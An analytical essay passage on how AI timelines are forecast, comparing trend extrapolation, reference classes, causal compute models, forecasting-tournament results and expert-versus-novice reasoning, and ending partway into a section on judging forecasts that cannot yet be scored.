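If the data can't determine a trend's shape, a complicated equation for it may not add much. The blogger dynomight came to this view in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* (2025), after reading the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027* and its critics. After starting with technical questions, such as which superexponential curve was best and how much probability to give it, dynomight ended up asking how much the maths contributed.

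Dynomight describes the classic way to forecast as thinking hard and making up some numbers. Using a mathematical model still means making up the numbers that go into it. The alternative is to plot the past data and draw plausible continuations by hand. Drawing 50 of them and counting how many cross a threshold by each year gives a rough probability distribution.

This criticism applies well to the superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* forecast. Forecasters who draw the curve have to examine their assumptions, and readers can judge the curve without following any code.

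But when two people's scribbles disagree, they can't tell whether one expects chips to run short or the other expects AI to speed up research, because the drawings include neither factor. The choice of axis also affects what people draw. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and an ever-steeper curve on an ordinary one, and people may extend the two quite differently. Like a fitted trend, a scribble also depends on which period of data it is based on, but this is harder to see because nobody records which points the forecaster was following.

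### Choosing a reference class

In the late 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people predicting how a project will go concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Kahneman later called predicting from a project's details the inside view and predicting from the results of similar projects the outside view. His favourite example was a team he had joined to write a school textbook on judgment. The team expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years to finish the book.

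Kahneman and Tversky did not suggest ignoring the inside view. They suggested moving the forecaster's own estimate towards the average for the class:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well such estimates have predicted outcomes in the past. If the textbook team had used a class average of 8.5 years and an r of 0.2, its two-year estimate would have become 7.2 years.

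AGI has no obvious class, since nobody has built it. Tom Davidson tried to get around this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on what he called semi-informative priors. He treated every year since 1956, when AI became a field of research, as an attempt that could have produced AGI and didn't. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in m, then after n failures:

chance of AGI in the next year = 1 ÷ (m + n)

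chance of AGI within k years = k ÷ (m + n + k − 1)

To choose m, Davidson looked at several reference classes, including ambitious goals that serious scientific fields had set themselves and technologies that transformed work and society. He favoured an m of about 300. With 64 failed years counted by 2020, this gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 (16 ÷ 379). An m of 100 gives 9% and an m of 1,000 gives 1.5%. He then counted attempts by the amount of research and computing instead of by calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so more attempts fell in the near future, and his central estimate rose to 8%.

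The calculation is a useful check on people who feel certain that AGI is either imminent or centuries away. But it uses no information about what AI systems can do. Repeating the calendar-year version in 2026 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 2.6%, because six more years have passed without AGI and only ten are left, even though AI improved enormously in those six years. Davidson meant the figure as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using other evidence.

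Other reference classes give different answers. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a sceptical post, lists several outside views on AGI by 2030. If investors expected it, interest rates would probably be very high, and they aren't. People have been wrongly predicting since the 1960s that AGI was near. Surveys of experts and skilled forecasters give some support to early dates, but they can point to around 2050 depending on how the question is worded. METR's trend is arguably an outside view too, because it relies on past outcomes rather than on how AI works.

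Choosing a reference class can be hard even when there are many past cases. In *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024), Molly Hickman describes a question she answered in September 2022 on INFER, a forecasting platform that the US government uses. It asked whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party on 31 December. She listed ways he might lose the post, such as death, retirement or a coup, gave each a small probability and combined them. She put the chance that he would stay at 72%, compared with the crowd's 94%, and he did stay.

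A reference class might have corrected her, depending on which one she used. Four general secretaries had left the post in the 40 years since the party re-created it in 1982, which suggests about a 3% chance of a departure in any three and a half months. But a party congress was due that October, and the general secretary had stepped down at two of the previous seven congresses, or 29%, almost the same as the 28% she had reached by listing causes. Most people who followed Chinese politics preferred the first figure because they knew that Xi had abolished the presidency's term limits in 2018 and showed no sign of leaving, so they needed some knowledge of causes to pick the right class.

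### What forecasting tournaments found

Geopolitical forecasting tournaments provide better evidence, because their forecasts can be checked against what happened. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran one from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a short training in probability that covered reference classes, averaging several estimates or models, extending trends, and common errors such as overconfidence.

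Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that the training improved accuracy. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues put the improvement at 6 to 11% over the tournament's four years, a good result for about an hour of teaching. But the trials tested the whole package, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reference classes. Later versions also taught forecasters to identify the key players in a political situation and their incentives, which is closer to causal analysis.

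A newer study examined the reasoning itself. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, took 55,463 forecasts from the same tournament, each with a written explanation. They had GPT-4o score every explanation from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning. Three of the patterns bear directly on the choice between approaches:

- Causal reasoning identifies at least one driver of the outcome and builds it into the forecast.
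- Statistical reasoning uses past cases or data, for example by working out how often something has happened in a comparison class.
- A statistical–causal blend does both.

Forecasters used causal reasoning in 77% of explanations and statistical reasoning in 19%. The researchers had expected statistical reasoning, and a blend of the two, to be associated with higher accuracy, and causal reasoning to make no difference.

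They then used a regression that weights each pattern and drops those that add little to the prediction. Each weight is the change in accuracy associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in that pattern's score, with the other patterns held constant. The table shows weights for single forecasts in Brier-score points, relative to other recent forecasts on the question, and weights for forecasters over a season in standard deviations.

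| Pattern | Weight, single forecasts | Weight, forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Statistical reasoning | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Statistical–causal blend | dropped | dropped |
| Inside view only | dropped | −0.027 |
| Probability matches the explanation | +0.023 | +0.046 |

Statistical reasoning did only very slightly better than causal reasoning. Stating a probability that fit one's own explanation mattered far more than either. Causal reasoning was associated with lower accuracy only when the researchers compared forecasters who were alike on the other reasoning patterns, not when they looked at it alone. Blending the two did not help predict accuracy once the model included the other patterns.

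The clearest result for forecasters is that a pure inside view, an explanation that covers only the current situation and never mentions precedent, is associated with lower accuracy. Similarly, scores from an older text-analysis program that detects comparison classes had a correlation of 0.28 with forecasters' accuracy, higher than any other measure from before language models. The evidence therefore supports adding a reference class to causal reasoning more than it supports giving up causal reasoning.

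A score combining all the patterns had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters, so it explained only about a quarter of the variance in accuracy between forecasters. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous season was a better predictor. Karvetski and colleagues also point out that people may write down reasons they didn't use. The study can't show whether Fermi estimates help, because the researchers discarded the pattern for breaking a problem into sub-problems, which appeared in fewer than 1% of explanations.

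The researchers also compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. Training made people use more statistical reasoning and combine it with causal reasoning more often, but the two groups were almost equally accurate, with average scores of −0.12 and −0.13 standard deviations. With groups this small, the comparison could easily miss a true effect of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so it doesn't overturn the earlier trials. It suggests that changing how people explain their forecasts is easier than making the forecasts more accurate.

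### Structured forecasts by language models

Telling language models to make a Fermi estimate did not improve their forecasts in the 2025 prompting experiments. Researchers have since tried imposing more structure. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built AuditForecast, a procedure for language models that can search the web. It combines a ready-made formula with separate causal adjustments:

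1. The model looks for a suitable formula, such as a standard model of price movements for a question about a share price. It finds the inputs and calculates a base probability.
2. It looks for relevant factors that the formula leaves out, such as a sudden political event, and discards any that overlap.
3. It gives each factor a multiplier and applies all the multipliers to the odds.

Suppose the base probability is 20%, or odds of 0.25, and two factors each multiply the odds by 1.5. The final odds are 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.56, or a probability of 36%. This assumes the factors are independent. If both come from the same piece of news, the forecaster should count it only once, which gives 27%.

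Cao and her co-authors compared AuditForecast with the same models searching and reasoning freely, on questions due to resolve in April and May 2026. Polymarket and Kalshi are betting markets, so their prices can be compared too. FutureX is a set of forecasting questions from various sources. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model | Questions | Free search | AuditForecast | Market price |
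|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4 | FutureX | 0.127 | 0.092 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | FutureX | 0.122 | 0.121 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.117 |
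| Gemini 3 Flash | FutureX | 0.167 | 0.132 | – |

AuditForecast beat free search in all nine comparisons, by 1% to 28%, and beat the market price in four of six comparisons. The gain was largest on topics with good formulas. With GPT-5.4 on Polymarket, the score improved by 21% on cryptocurrency questions and by less than 1% on sport.

Removing the second and third steps, which leaves only the formula, made the forecasts worse for every model on every set of questions. This is the closest thing to a direct test of a formula against a formula plus causes, but it doesn't show that causes alone would do better than a formula. None of the categories Cao and colleagues report is about AI compute or timelines.

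The same five researchers, at Pennsylvania State University, also built ForecastCompass (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which gives a language model a memory of which factors mattered on earlier questions. The paper's example is a forecast of an app's place in a ranking. An ordinary memory might record that the app had a strong brand and many downloads, whereas ForecastCompass records that recent movement in the ranking is a better guide to the next few days, and that popularity tends to make forecasters overconfident. After each week's questions resolve, the system compares its reasoning with the outcomes and revises its memory.

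Chang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of questions. In all four combinations, its average Brier score was better than the same model's with no memory or with any of four general-purpose memory systems. The memory also contains advice on how confident to be, so the gain may not come from the factors alone. The method needs a steady supply of resolved questions, which people forecasting AGI dates or estimating undisclosed compute don't have.

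### Questions only a causal model can answer

Trend lines and reference classes can't show what would happen if one factor changed and the rest of the world responded, such as how a chip shortage would affect when AGI arrives. Their forecasts stay the same when the causes change, unless somebody redraws the line or picks another class.

Asking for a forecast under each scenario doesn't solve this. In an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 estimated a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage if Congress paused the training of frontier AI before the end of 2026, and an 8% chance if it didn't. Claude's reasoning was that Congress would pass such a law only after a severe shock, and that the same shock would probably cause the damage. The forecasts were reasonable, but they were useless for deciding whether to pause training.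 A policymaker could misread them to mean that a pause would make disaster about eight times more likely.

FutureSearch's solution is to tell the model to imagine advising a specific person about to make a decision that is hard to reverse. The company says this works about as well as a good human adviser, but bases that on reading the model's reasoning, not on scored outcomes.

Compute and time horizons have both grown quickly since 2019, but a third factor, such as investment, might have caused both increases. To predict what slower compute growth would do to time horizons, a forecaster has to say how compute affects them.

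### What if compute slows down?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work this out with a model that has two links. In the first, a system's time horizon depends on the effective compute used to train it. If the horizon grows as a fixed power of effective compute, then:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + algorithmic progress)

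Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm. The number γ is how strongly the horizon responds, and they estimate it at 0.454.

The second link explains algorithmic progress. They borrow a formula from the economics of research, in which ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and apply it to the compute that developers use for experiments:

yearly improvement in algorithms ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

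A is the efficiency of current algorithms and E is experimental compute. The constant β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at λ ÷ β times that rate. If training and experimental compute also grow in step, the two links combine into:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

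The model multiplies the growth rate of compute by constants to get the growth rate of the time horizon, so halving the first halves the second. A time horizon that doubled every 7 months would then double every 14. The forecasters don't need a separate value for each constant, because the past ratio of the two growth rates gives the constants' combined effect.

They applied the ratio to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press. In that projection, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. AI with a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the trend continued. For an 80% chance, the delay would be seven years.

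A slowdown in growth delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown. Suppose the growth rate halves two years from now. A milestone that was three years away would arrive after four years, and one that was six years away would arrive after ten.

The evidence for the first link is fairly good. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, since models in a family share methods and differ mainly in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, and 95% after they corrected for Meta training every size on the same data. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, though, and the line seemed to flatten for the largest models. If the flattening is real, the delay to week-long tasks grows from two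 years to seven.

They offer no such test of the second link, though the size of the slowdown depends heavily on it. With their value of 0.95 for λ ÷ β, experiments account for almost half of the growth in time horizons. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by only 26%, and the doubling time would rise from 7 months to 9.4 instead of 14. Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. If their number keeps growing at its old rate, the slowdown is 45% instead of 50%.

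The model also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more compute, which rules out the feedback that drives Davidson's model. The forecasters describe their results as conditional on this assumption.

METR's newer data also raise a difficulty for the causal model, which starts from the observation that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024 instead of every 196, their growth rate has risen 2.2-fold, and the model implies that the growth rate of compute should have risen by as much. If it didn't, something else sped up the growth in horizons, and the switch to reasoning models is an obvious candidate. New data can therefore contradict the causal model's account of why horizons grow, whereas they would only make a trend line steeper. That is a good reason to build a causal model even if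 its first forecast turns out to be wrong.

Causal models also depend on how their builders arrange the factors. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the same group's model for *AI 2027*, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. This gap is larger than the 17 months between METR's fastest and slowest trends in the table above, though METR's trends forecast a different event.

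Hickman had a similar experience with the risk of an AI catastrophe. She got 1.7% using a colleague's three main conditions (motive, means and opportunity) and 16.1% using six steps from a well-known report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. She found both breakdowns plausible. She recommends trying several, averaging them with more weight on the ones that make most sense, and then relying on your intuition. The ordinary average of her two answers is 8.9%, but the geometric mean, which suits estimates made by multiplying, is 5.2%.

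## Do experts break problems down better than novices?

Hickman's two breakdowns of the same risk gave answers that differed almost tenfold, so it matters who chooses the parts. In physics, experts clearly choose better parts than beginners do. The evidence from forecasting is weaker. Experts have forecast AI more accurately than skilled general forecasters, but both groups badly underestimated how fast spending and test scores would rise.

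### How physicists and students sort problems

*Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) reports four small studies. In the first, eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 textbook problems into groups by how they would solve them. They had no pencil or paper, so they had to judge the problems by reading them.

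Both sets of students made between eight and nine groups on average, and sorted the problems almost the same way the second time. But all eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven of them paired two about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight PhD students paired problems that looked nothing alike, because the same law, such as the conservation of energy, would solve both. The PhD students also took longer, 45 seconds a problem compared with 30, perhaps because it takes more thought to work out which law applies than to notice a slope.

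The second study used 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately, so two problems might both involve a spring but need different laws. Chi and her co-authors describe how one person at each of four levels sorted them. The beginner grouped the problems by object, and the physics professor grouped them by law, with one problem out of place. A fourth-year undergraduate was in between, grouping them by law but splitting those groups by object.

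The third study gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they knew about each of 20 types of problem, such as "inclined plane". Both groups could describe the slope, the block and the friction. The experts also said which laws to use and when each one applied. The novices' rules ended in goals, such as finding the mass, without a method for reaching them.

In the last study, two physicists and two students with A grades described their basic approach to each of the 20 problems. The physicists named a law and agreed on almost every problem. The students either spoke in generalities or started writing equations.

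In one problem, a block falls from a height onto a spring and compresses it. An expert set the energy the block loses equal to the energy stored in the spring at its maximum compression. A novice recalled two formulas for force, one for the block's weight and one for the push of the spring, and set them equal. Both formulas are correct, but the resulting equation leaves out the height, so it gives the same compression however far the block falls. For a one-kilogram block falling one metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the novice's equation gives 1 cm, while the correct answer is 15 cm.

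This is the weakness of formula search. A forecaster could make the same mistake by multiplying parameters, training tokens and 6 to estimate the total training compute of a reasoning model. The formula contains the right unknown, but it covers only pre-training, so it would miss the compute used in post-training.

Experts and novices seem to notice similar things in a problem. When eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, their choices largely overlapped, and the experts circled fewer words. The experts were better at drawing inferences from the words, for example that "neglecting friction" means no external forces act, which suggests using conservation of momentum.

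### Working backwards from the unknown

*Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981), a second report from the same laboratory, reviews what novices do next. Novices start with an equation that contains the unknown. If it contains another quantity they don't know, they look for an equation containing that one, and so on. Experts start with the quantities they know and calculate whatever those allow until they reach the answer.

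Suppose someone wants the cost of a training run and knows its compute, the chips' peak speed, their utilisation and the rental price. Someone working backwards would write cost as price times chip-hours, then look for a formula for the missing chip-hours. Someone working forwards, as experts do, would calculate the chip-hours from the first three numbers, then multiply by the price. Both methods give the same answer, but the expert's is faster. One study found a fourfold difference in speed.

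That study, by Simon and Simon in 1978, compared only one expert with one novice. Two simple computer programs with essentially the same equations available could reproduce the order in which each person used equations, so the novice didn't lack formulas. Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980), in *Models of competence in solving physics problems*, extended the programs to more kinds of problem. They attributed the difference in skill to how people select principles and how automatically they apply them. In a summary of the same team's related article in *Science*, Hambrick (1998) stresses that experts also have far more knowledge, and that familiar patterns lead them to the relevant part of it.

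Larkin also wrote a program that solved problems like a novice at first and like an expert after practice. Whenever it solved an equation by working backwards, it stored the step as a rule it could apply directly the next time, so after enough problems it worked forwards.

This research is of limited use to forecasters for two reasons. First, experts go back to planning from the goal when problems get harder. Searching for formulas is therefore partly what anyone does without a stored routine, including a specialist estimating GPT-5's compute. Second, Larkin's program learned from problems it could solve. Estimators of training compute can occasionally check their work, when a developer discloses a figure, but nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

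Textbook problems also supply every number the solver needs, and physicists agree on which law applies. That agreement let Chi and her co-authors judge how well people sorted the problems. AI forecasting has no equivalent of the conservation of energy. Scaling laws are probably the closest, but they give little idea of when a model could do a scientist's job. Forecasters who start from causes can also get the causes wrong. Chi, Glaser and Rees cite an experiment in which many students, including some who had taken college physics, believed that an object leaving a spiral tube would keep curving.

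### Tetlock's political experts

To test expert forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in 2005. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease or no change.

On average, the experts were roughly as accurate as someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. They easily beat undergraduates. But specialists did little better in their own field than experts from other fields did, so most of the benefit seems to have come from a modest amount of knowledge.

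How the experts reasoned mattered more. Those who explained events through one big idea (Tetlock's "hedgehogs") did worse than those who drew on many ("foxes"). The physics experts did well by finding the single law that governed a problem, but in politics, people who thought they had found such a law were usually less accurate.

### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could revise their forecasts after discussion.

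Some questions matched factors in the timeline models, so the answers can be compared with the models' inputs. Hadshar (2023) made this comparison for Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The table adds later data, converted from growth rates that Epoch AI measured. The cost in the last column is for Grok 4, calculated from Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million chip-hours at $1.50 to $3.00 each.

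| Factor | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $370–740 million (2025) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | about 9 months |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5–2.3 years |
| Time for the compute needed for a fixed result to halve | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | about 8 months |

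The superforecasters were further off than Cotra on the first three factors, even though they answered two years after her report. Their second and third answers together imply that physical compute grows about 1.3-fold a year. Cotra's imply 1.7-fold, and actual growth since 2020 has been about fivefold a year. Both sets of forecasts are averages up to 2050 and 2100, so they could look better if growth stalls. But if spending starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years, as the superforecasters predicted, the largest run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million, and xAI probably passed that in 2025.

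The $35 million forecast may already have been too low when the superforecasters made it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. Cottier and colleagues later put the hardware and electricity for its final run at $40 million, using the method that gives lower costs, though nobody outside OpenAI could have known this at the time. The tournament's question covered unreleased models, and Cotra had assumed that the most expensive run would probably be unreleased. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters did not highlight that possibility in their forecasts.

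They did better than Cotra on algorithmic progress, but the question probably helped them, because it asked only about image classifiers and she had adjusted her figure for transformative AI. The question on computing prices asked for a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra allowed for large buyers' discounts. That difference explains most of the gap between the two estimates of computing per dollar in the mid-2020s.

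### Experts and superforecasters compared

Hadshar reports the two groups' estimates of the Direct Approach inputs separately. The forecasters' ranges run from the median of their 5th-percentile answers to the median of their 95th-percentile answers. Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals, so the two sets of ranges aren't exactly comparable.

| Input | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
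| Cost of the largest run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Algorithmic progress per year | 1.6–4.5× | 1.2–1.6× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

The experts' estimate of the starting cost was closer to the truth, but their range for its growth was hardly better. Spending on the largest runs has since grown by about 150% a year, above even Epoch AI's range. Hadshar's post also gives a second range for Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress, equivalent to 2.2-fold to 5.6-fold, without explaining the difference. Both ranges are well above what either group of forecasters expected.

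The experts in this comparison were not all AI specialists, because too few AI specialists answered these questions for a separate analysis. About a third of the experts who answered specialised in other subjects, such as nuclear weapons.

One team explained that it reached its lower estimates, including its median, by applying a modest multiplier to what projects cost at the time. For its higher estimates, it followed Cotra and considered how much an AI system might earn, how much technology companies could afford and what share of national income governments had spent on past megaprojects. This second approach, which breaks spending down by its causes, came closer to what happened.

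Forecasters who expected low spending also gave causal reasons. Training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and developers were running out of text to train on. One team concluded that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", a language model that DeepMind had released that year. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about 36 times the roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP that the parameters-and-tokens formula gives for Chinchilla. The forecasters were right that text was running short, but they overestimated how much this would hold developers back.

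Discussion didn't correct the error. The experts' first forecasts of spending in 2030 were much higher than the superforecasters'. After the teams talked, the experts lowered theirs a lot and the superforecasters raised theirs a little. In the Argentine experiments, groups improved their estimates by correcting one another's numbers, but here the experts changed their forecasts more, even though theirs had been better.

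### When the parts and the whole disagree

Using the superforecasters' median answers in Cotra's model moves its median date from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because they expected spending to grow slowly. Their most aggressive inputs give about 2065. These dates are outputs of the model and don't reflect what the superforecasters believed. At the end of the tournament, the organisers asked participants directly for the chance of transformative AI, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, by 2070.

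| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Cotra's model with their inputs | 35% | not given |
| Their own direct answer | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' direct answer is a ninth of what Cotra's model gives with their inputs, and a fourteenth of what the Direct Approach gives. Part of the gap comes from the question, because a developer might have enough compute for transformative AI decades before the economy grows as fast as the question requires. The rest presumably comes from the amount of compute required, which the tournament didn't ask about. Hadshar thinks the participants would probably have rejected Cotra's assumptions about it.

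The direct answers are also inconsistent. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of 15% growth by 2070 and 3% by 2100, although the second period includes the first. The experts gave 16% and 10%. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072. Breaking a question into parts can't remove such contradictions, but it makes people state beliefs that others can compare.

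### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the tournament questions that had come due. Across all subjects, it found little difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

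| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Knowing the subject helped, but the experts still gave the Olympiad result less than a one-in-eleven chance. However, participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies.

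The review also found no link between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so readers can't use these scores to decide whether the superforecasters' 3.75% or the experts' 16% is the better forecast for 2070.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, and in April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

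The condition matters because someone who holds the first two views gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so their even-odds date is later. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is the same mistake as in 2022. However, faster progress on benchmarks doesn't show how much sooner AI will match professionals in every occupation.

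### Language models and professional forecasters

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested 12 language models on 464 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The questions opened in the second half of 2024, after the models' training data ended, and each model received summaries of relevant news. Each model forecast every question five times. Lu compared these forecasts with those of ten people with strong records whom Metaculus had paid to answer some of the same questions.

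Lu concludes that the professionals were far ahead by comparing their median Brier score across questions, 0.0225, with the average score of OpenAI's o3, the best model, which was 0.1352. The professionals' average was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's. On a smaller set of newer questions, the professionals averaged 0.122 and the best model 0.131, a gap well within the margin of error.

The median and the average differ so much because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a few of them raised the average. Someone who puts 85% on the correct answer scores 0.0225, so the professionals were at least that sure of the correct answer on about half the questions. The averages still don't show that o3 had caught up, because the professionals answered only 157 of the 334 questions in the main set, and those may have been harder or easier than the rest. Metaculus made its own comparison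 on shared questions and found the professionals ahead.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of language models, adjusts for question difficulty. In October 2025, superforecasters led with a score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have since improved. In the spring 2026 test by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 beat the market price on both betting sites even without their structured procedure. Market prices are a demanding comparison, though they aren't the same as professional forecasts.

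These tests use short-term questions. Lu's questions resolved 38 days after the forecast on average, and the models had recent news about most of them. The models scored worse on economics than on politics, and o3's score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 when Lu asked for a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the answer.

None of this requires a model to choose good factors for an unfamiliar quantity, which the novices in the physics studies struggled to do. The small models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested also chose poor factors when they listed their own.

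## How can a forecast be judged when its answer is unknown?

Lu could score professional forecasters and language models on Metaculus questions because those questions eventually get answers. Outsiders can't yet do the same for an estimate of GPT-5's training compute or a date for AGI. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) surveyed experts for *Forecasting AI Progress* on what the field should study, and one of the highest priorities was how to validate forecasts that have only partly resolved. Researchers have several substitutes for a known answer, and each can expose some bad forecasts, but a forecast can pass all of them and still be wrong.

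### Why ordinary scoring fails

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but it needs an outcome to compare with the forecast. For an undisclosed number, an organiser could collect estimates now and score them if the developer ever publishes it. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that even a small chance of checking preserves the incentive to answer honestly, because multiplying every payment by the same probability doesn't change which answer has the highest expected payment.

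This stops working if the chance of disclosure depends on the number. Suppose a forecaster thinks GPT-5 is equally likely to have used 5 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and expects OpenAI to publish the figure only if it is the higher one. The forecaster then expects to be paid only if the answer is 2 × 10²⁶, so it makes sense to report that number with certainty.

Forecasts of distant events are hard to score because feedback is slow. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. Someone who forecasts 0% every year has a perfect record until the catastrophe happens, on average after 50 years. If it happens in year 50, the yearly Brier scores add up to 1.00 for that person and 0.98 for someone who correctly forecast 2% every year. The better forecaster has the worse total for the first 49 years and finishes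 only 0.02 ahead.

Some outcomes also make the reward worthless. Sempere gives the example of a question about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. Forecasters have a reason to say no, because a prize would mean little to them if the answer were yes. Definitions are a problem too. One of Sempere's colleagues knew of at least five for "human-level AGI".

### Grading the parts

People can judge a forecast before its answer is known by scoring the factors that will have answers soon. The forecaster writes down a value and a range for each of these factors, such as next year's growth in training compute, and someone checks them when the data arrive. Critics of Cotra's model used this method to find that its rate of algorithmic progress was much too low, long before anyone could check its dates.

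Even a factor that can be checked needs a careful definition. Sempere points out that compute per dollar is unclear when a developer such as Inflection raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and pays them $1 billion for chips and data centres.

Grading forecasters on the factors that can already be checked can't settle a disagreement about a factor whose value is still unknown. Suppose two forecasters predict that effective compute will grow 15-fold a year, and both get the same score because the prediction is exactly right. If one thinks AGI needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute and the other thinks it needs twelve, the first will forecast AGI in 5.1 years and the second in 10.2.

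Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Sempere suggests that assuming "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good habit for short-term questions and possibly a bad one for long-term questions.

A forecast can also get each factor right but link them incorrectly. A forecaster could correctly predict both compute and time horizons for 2027 and still be wrong that compute drives time horizons. To test the link, researchers need to know both quantities for the same systems.

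### Seven systems with both measurements

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how often that is possible. His audit covers public evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 selected AI systems, of which 35 are open-weight (anyone can download the trained model) and 27 are closed. The table is derived from his counts.

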